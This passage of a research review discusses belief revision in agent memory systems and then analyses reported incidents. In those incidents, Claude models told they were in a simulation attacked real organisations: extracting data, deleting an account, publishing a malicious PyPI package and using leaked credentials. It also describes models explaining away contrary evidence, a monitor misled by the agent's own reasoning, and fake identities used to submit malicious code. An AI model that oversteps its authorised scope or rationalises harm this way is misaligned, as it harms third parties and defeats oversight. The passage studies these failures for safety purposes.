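Comparing these later scores with the original ones would be misleading. Even with one of the simpler methods, Gemini 3 Flash scored 70% here, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 46% on Type II conflicts in the original test. In the new test, the two-step search clearly helped, since Qwen's score fell by 26 percentage points without it.

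CUPMem was even more accurate than TRACE in a smaller comparison, scoring 81% to TRACE's 59%, but it used four times as many tokens. As absences grew longer, TRACE's score fell from 73% to 43% and its token use more than doubled. TRACE gave no consistent advantage when updates stated explicitly what had replaced what, because ordinary storage could already handle them.

Another of their tests shows that correct answers are a poor measure of memory. Agents that returned with an empty memory still answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. TRACE kept 93% to 98% of the valid information and rejected more than 98% of the invalid information, yet its answer accuracy was similar or slightly lower.

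### Testing a link and looking for other support

*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces StateGraph, which infers links between beliefs from conversation and then tests them. Suppose a user is free on Friday afternoon, so the agent concludes that a review at three o'clock is feasible and plans to schedule it. The user then mentions a flight that afternoon. This directly contradicts the belief that the user is free, but not the belief that the review is feasible.

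The system finds possible links through cues such as a shared task, an earlier inference or words like "because". It then uses a language model to test whether the second belief in each link would still hold if the first were false and everything else stayed the same. Bonanno's reading of contraction uses a similar supposition. If the second belief would fail, the link is strict. If it would become uncertain or has other support, the link is weak. If it would be unaffected, the system rejects the link.

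When a premise later fails, the system first looks for current evidence that supports each dependent conclusion by another route, excluding circular support and support that depends on the failed premise. It retracts a conclusion only if the link to the premise is strict and no other support remains. A second source can thus preserve a conclusion after the first has failed, as the light curtain does in the robot cell.

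The researchers tested the system on 50 cases that they wrote themselves, using DeepSeek-v4-Flash.

| Version | Rate of needless retractions |
|---|---|
| Full StateGraph | 5.2% |
| Without testing the links | 19.0% |
| Without looking for other support | 21.0% |
| A language model revising the full history without a graph | 29.0% |

The full system's rate of missed retractions was 10.8%. CUPMem, which the researchers reimplemented, had rates of 29.6% for missed retractions and 10.6% for needless ones. StateGraph's advantage was largest when the consequence was at least three steps from the change.

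This is early evidence. There were only 10 to 15 cases at each depth, the researchers ran no significance tests, and their records do not show how many times they ran each version. They also left out their results on the agents' decisions, so the figures describe only how the memory labelled beliefs. The same language model proposes the links, tests them and looks for other support, so one misunderstanding can pass all three stages. StateGraph and CUPMem scored almost the same on STALE, at 52.0% and 51.7%.

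Tether, PACMI and StateGraph also share a first author and come from overlapping groups, and each group tested its system on a benchmark it had designed. Their shared finding that links help is therefore weaker evidence than the same finding from three independent trials would be.

### A memory designed around the AGM postulates

*Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) starts from the theory of belief revision and presents a memory system called Kumiho. The system stores each belief as a series of versions that cannot be changed, with a movable tag on the current one. If a client who liked warm colours now prefers cool ones, Kumiho adds a new version, links it to the old one as its replacement and moves the tag. Agents that use Kumiho also record which results depend on which others. An operation called AnalyzeImpact follows those links to list conclusions that may need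 review.

Park claims to prove that Kumiho satisfies the five basic AGM postulates for revision, as well as relevance and core-retainment, the two postulates that limit needless loss from a belief base. He rejects recovery, the postulate that an agent who deletes a belief and later accepts it again should regain everything it lost in the deletion. He leaves open whether Kumiho satisfies the two supplementary postulates, so he does not claim a guarantee against circular preferences.

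The proofs apply to a deliberately simple logic of separate facts, such as "the client prefers warm colours". If no group of stored facts implies another, the only kernel for a fact is the fact itself, and giving it up means deleting it. The postulates are then easy to satisfy, but they do little to prevent the failure in the grouse case. Because the verdict on grouse does not follow logically from the verdict on its key, a memory could satisfy every postulate that Park claims and still contain "grouse passed" after somebody revoked onyx.

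Park also ran 49 automated scenarios, and Kumiho satisfied the claimed postulates in all of them. These results are evidence that the program follows its specification in those scenarios, but they don't show whether the agent gives up the right premise. On LoCoMo-Plus, a test of whether an assistant remembers and respects things a user implied earlier, Kumiho scored 93.3%, against 45.7% for the best published alternative. When the benchmark's creators repeated the test, Kumiho scored in the mid-80s. That is still a large lead, but the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent retracts beliefs. Park has a commercial interest in these results, since Kumiho Inc. offers the core server as a cloud service.

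### Having the evidence and acting on it

*Operative Contexts* distinguishes the information an agent stores from the information that guides its behaviour. In several of these trials, the new fact reached the prompt but did not affect what the agent did. LightMem retrieved the new evidence for 68% of STALE's policy adaptation questions, but even when it had retrieved this evidence, 79% of its answers were wrong. For questions that presupposed the old belief, this error rate was 99%.

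LightMem often stored the old and new evidence side by side. When new evidence arrived, the system found the corresponding old memory in 60.5% of cases, but it classified only 3.3% of those memories as needing an update.

Kumiho gave about 27 wrong answers on LoCoMo-Plus, and it had retrieved the right memory for about 21 of them. The agent in the grouse trials had similar trouble using information it had. Wang and colleagues analyzed objects that still carried an outdated pass and that the agent had decided on without a check. The agent published 199 of these 318 objects, even with a note about the failed premise in the prompt. Showing the whole store to both the writer and the agent reduced unsafe publications downstream of a failure from 62% to 25%, which is still far too many.

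It seems safer for the memory to withdraw a conclusion than to show the agent why it might be wrong. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches using Tether's links. The agent published 2.6% of the objects with upstream failures when the program gave it the records behind each verdict but left the verdict as "passed", and 0.3% when the program withdrew the verdict.

### When links are missing

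Withdrawal works only if the memory contains the right links, and even good systems miss many of them. StateGraph's search found 62.5% of the true dependencies in its test cases. In the grouse trials, the researchers deleted some of Tether's links. With 5% missing, the agent published 5.8% of the objects with upstream failures, and with 20% missing, it published 21%. False links made the agent run more checks but did not make it less safe under the same instructions.

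Missing links can also cause needless retractions. The robot arm, for example, has to move slowly both because a trainee is nearby and because its brake is worn. If the memory doesn't link the worn brake to this restriction, the controller drops the restriction as soon as the trainee leaves, and the arm may speed up with a worn brake. Needless retractions are the dangerous mistake when a belief calls for caution, whereas missed retractions are the dangerous mistake when a belief gives permission, such as "grouse may be published".

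A designer who knows that links are missing can have the agent repeat the check before any action that could do serious harm. Wang and colleagues likewise advise that when the links in their own system are incomplete, an agent should still verify everything if even one failing publication would be unacceptable.

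## Case reports: models told they were in a simulation

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, uses capture-the-flag exercises to measure how well a model can break into computers. The model gets a fictional scenario and must retrieve secret information, the flag, from another machine. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes exercises in which the model was told in its prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. This was false, because a misconfiguration had left the test environments, built by the company Irregular, connected to the internet. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems.

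The statement in the prompt was a safety-relevant premise because its truth determined whether the task was a harmless exercise or an attack on strangers. Claude Opus 4.7 encountered evidence against it in four runs, which all hit the same company. The other two models, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model, each did so in one run.

In July Anthropic wrote that the models had attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the simulation. Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew that explanation. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about its models' beliefs based only on their written reasoning. It had since replayed the runs from chosen points with edited evidence, interrupted them with questions, and examined the models' activations. It now attributed the attacks to biased reasoning,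 in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and to recklessness in pursuit of the task.

### The permission to attack as a belief base

Anthropic does not describe the incidents in terms of belief revision, so the reconstruction here is an interpretation. It gives each model three beliefs:

- The environment is simulated.
- If the environment is simulated, every target in it is in scope.
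- If a target is in scope, the model may attack it.

Together, the three beliefs imply that the model may attack any machine it can reach. The first belief came from the prompt and the third from the nature of the exercise. The models supplied the second themselves, because none of the prompts specified which systems were in scope.

A model that gives up the first belief loses this argument for attacking, but it does not learn that the attack is forbidden. Whether it stops therefore depends on its decision rule, as with the robot arm.

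| Model | "The environment is simulated" | "The target is in scope" | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Gave it up | Kept it for a new reason | Continued in all four runs |
| Mythos 5 | Doubted it briefly, then kept it | Kept it | Continued until the session timed out |
| Research model | Kept it after testing it, gave it up much later | Gave it up too | Stopped after breaking in |

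### A new reason for the same permission

Opus 4.7 spent most of its time attacking the intended target without success. It then found a real company whose name almost matched the fictional one. In all four runs it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, and in two it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It went on to extract data in all four runs, and in the run Anthropic studied most closely it also deleted a user's account.

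Opus 4.7 therefore stopped believing it was in a simulation but still believed it had permission, on the new but weak grounds that the company shared the target's name and could be reached from the exercise network. When Anthropic interrupted the run with questions, the model said in 89% of its answers that the company was real and in 75% that it had authorization. When asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model conceded every time that the authorization did not. It rarely raised the matter unprompted. When the researchers replayed key moments, its reasoning questioned ownership or authorization only 1.5% of the time.

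In further replays, the researchers inserted different pieces of evidence to test which belief the attack depended on. They counted how often the model then interacted with the company's site, even if it only read pages.

| Evidence added | Replays in which Opus 4.7 interacted with the site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record of a business several years old | 67% |
| A banner on the site prohibiting access | 23% |
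| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Evidence against Opus 4.7's authorization made a difference, but more proof that the company was real did not, because the model had already accepted that it was. Anthropic thinks a prompt stating which systems were in scope would probably have prevented the incidents, and these replays support that view.

The September assessment added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the exercise, but the command failed. It tried seven more times and broke into a third party's machine between attempts. None of its reasoning called the environment simulated, but 87% of its reasoning passages treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise, and that belief was enough to sustain the attack.

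### Explaining the evidence away

Mythos 5 decided to reach its target by publishing a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. Early in the run, it noticed that the registry seemed real and wrote that, if it was, publishing there would be a real-world attack and "NOT okay". In its next step, it rejected this conclusion because it did not recognise the authorities that had issued the sites' security certificates, although they were genuine, and because it took the system date of 2026 as a sign of staging. Fifteen real systems later installed the package, and Mythos 5 treated them as scripted actors. One, at a security company, leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter the company's database.

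Each time, Mythos 5 accepted what it observed but gave up the assumption that only the real internet would produce it. An agent can always keep believing it is in a simulation this way, since a sufficiently elaborate simulation could contain anything. But Mythos 5 did not treat the belief as beyond revision. When Anthropic replayed the run with an added line stating that the connection led to a live host on the public internet and not a replica, the model never continued the upload by that route. In 22% of those replays, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

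It is harder to say how unreasonable Mythos 5 was. In July Anthropic pointed out that test environments often include realistic details, so a target's realism is not clear evidence that it is real. In Goldszmidt and Pearl's terms, a detail that is equally likely in a good test environment and on the real internet has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not shift the belief.

In the September assessment, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the run on its own, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly treated the incoming evidence as real in 1% of actions, assigned it to the simulation in 72%, and ignored the question in 27%. But the copies were asked whether the output was real, which Mythos 5 was not, and they hadn't seen the earlier context, in which Mythos 5 had read that everything was simulated.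 A careful reasoner in its position would also have called less of the evidence real than the copies did, though hardly as little as 1%.

Trust in the prompt cannot explain how the model's answers changed over time. The researchers paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to the upload, it acknowledged this possibility in as many as 88% of its answers. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package around action 1,400. By then the model had seen far more evidence that the internet was real, so its answers had moved in the wrong direction. The share rose back to about 40% after the system replaced earlier parts of the transcript with a summary, which contained no new evidence about the internet.

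Questioning the model had a similar effect. In one replay, it estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When asked why it was proceeding despite that risk, it called the figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 2% or less, although the question gave it no new information about the target. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it switched to claiming certainty in 56% of cases and stopped or reduced its actions in 7%.

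### A late stop

The research model was about as capable as Mythos 5. It lost its intended target when the environment shut that machine down on schedule after 24 hours. The model then spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet it could reach was real. It found genuine certificates, but also replies that seemed too fast and a well-known public file store that seemed to be missing. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet, assumed that neighbouring machines were other competitors' targets, and broke into one. It stopped only after it later recognised the name of a real company and declared the company out of scope.

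This was the only run in which giving up the belief in a simulation also removed the permission to attack. In July Anthropic noted that its newest model had behaved best, but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. The models had faced different exercises, and two of the models had one run each.

The later replays justify the warning. In Anthropic's replays from the moment when the research model recognised the company, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, it never stopped. It always stopped when they began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real, and never when they began it with a statement that the internet was simulated. The research model reliably stopped once it accepted that the company was real, but it rarely accepted this.

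The model showed the same pattern when researchers asked whether it would go ahead if it knew for certain that its target was real. It said no in 225 of 300 responses, but in 210 of those 225 it continued the task anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated or taking a narrower action. The model had a sound rule about real targets but avoided applying it by denying that the target was real.

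The research model also had an incentive to make that denial, because it could no longer complete the task honestly. When the researchers gave it a command it could use to end the exercise without penalty if the environment had failed, it used the command in every replay, within four turns of losing its target. Offering a way out at that point worked better than waiting for the model to recognise its mistake.

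### Whether the belief controlled the action

The reconstruction assumes that the models attacked because of what they believed, and the results for Mythos 5 cast some doubt on this. In replays, Anthropic added signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to the upload. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%.

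One explanation is that the added evidence weakened the belief without removing it, and Mythos 5 would attack as long as a simulation seemed more likely than not. If so, its decision rule was at fault, because even a small chance of hitting a real target was reason enough to stop.

Another explanation is that the model had already decided what to do and wrote about a simulation to justify it. Some evidence supports this. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when the researchers described the question as a private note that no operator would read, compared with 13% otherwise. A tool that translates activations into text also produced text suggesting that the environment was real at 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning called it simulated. But the tool can invent such descriptions, and Anthropic considers its results inconclusive. The single line that stopped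 the upload is also evidence that the belief had some effect.

A third result does not fit the theory of belief revision. The researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before the decision, but in only 40% when three turns of its own activity came between the two. Nothing had refuted the reminder, and it was still in the model's context. In AGM theory, a belief the agent has not given up keeps its full force, however long ago the agent acquired it.

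The agent's mistaken belief could also spread to the system monitoring it. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript past a monitor, a language model that looks for sabotage and reckless behaviour. The monitor flagged about 50% of the actions when it could not see the agent's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. If a monitor relies on the agent's account of its situation, its approval is not independent support for the agent's premise.

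### Training and newer models

Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5 may have learned in training to rank the belief "the environment is simulated" above the evidence, though nobody specified that ordering, because many training environments really are simulations and an uncertain model may lean towards that conclusion. In about 0.025% of its reinforcement learning episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that a website or application was not real. The rate fell as training went on, so training did not obviously reward the habit, and Anthropic found no definite root cause.

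The company found a partial remedy by training another version of Mythos 5 with more tasks that teach limits, such as impossible tasks that reward the model only for accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, this version averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

Anthropic also built a simulated copy of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, two newer models. In every harmful run, the model regarded the situation as fake in some way. In about a quarter of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it accepted that the computers were real but decided the people were bots or actors. Since the situation really was fake, these runs don't test whether the newer models would give up that belief if it were false.

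The next release suggests that a model's conduct can improve while it still suspects a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being evaluated. Yet it used files or credentials outside a deliberately weak sandbox in only 3.1% of test scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. It may no longer infer from "this is a simulation" that everything is in scope. Or it may behave well because it suspects a test, in which case its caution depends on that suspicion alone and would lose its basis in real use.

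### Independent review and other incidents

Almost all the evidence about what these models believed comes from their developer, which relied heavily on other language models to classify their reasoning and answers. The developer also has a stake in the conclusion, because a false belief caused by a misconfigured test looks less like a fault in the model. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi lists a critic's complaints, including that the company told Congress the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration and later retreated from that claim.

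Outsiders can check the model's reasoning against the evidence it encountered in one case, because the September assessment includes the Mythos 5 transcript, which Anthropic promised in July to publish within a week. The journalist Hakan (2026) also reports in *Edition 14* that someone outside the company had identified the package on PyPI. This corroborates the upload but not any claim about what the model believed.

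METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. It does not appear to have published its findings by early November 2026. Two other METR publications from that autumn could be mistaken for these findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's August risk report. The other, a report of 5 November, is about the use of AI in Anthropic's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) describes it as separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents.

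Reports of other incidents in 2026 contain less information about what the models believed. Anthropic compared its own cases with the attack by OpenAI's models on the software platform Hugging Face. It described how those models escaped from an isolated environment, but did not say whether they thought their target was real.

A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute is more informative because a mistaken assurance that the internet was out of reach cannot explain the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) states that the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access when the model took a series of unauthorized actions online. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic later judged this behaviour severe because the model had created fake identities and used them to submit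 malicious code to the software-sharing site GitHub.
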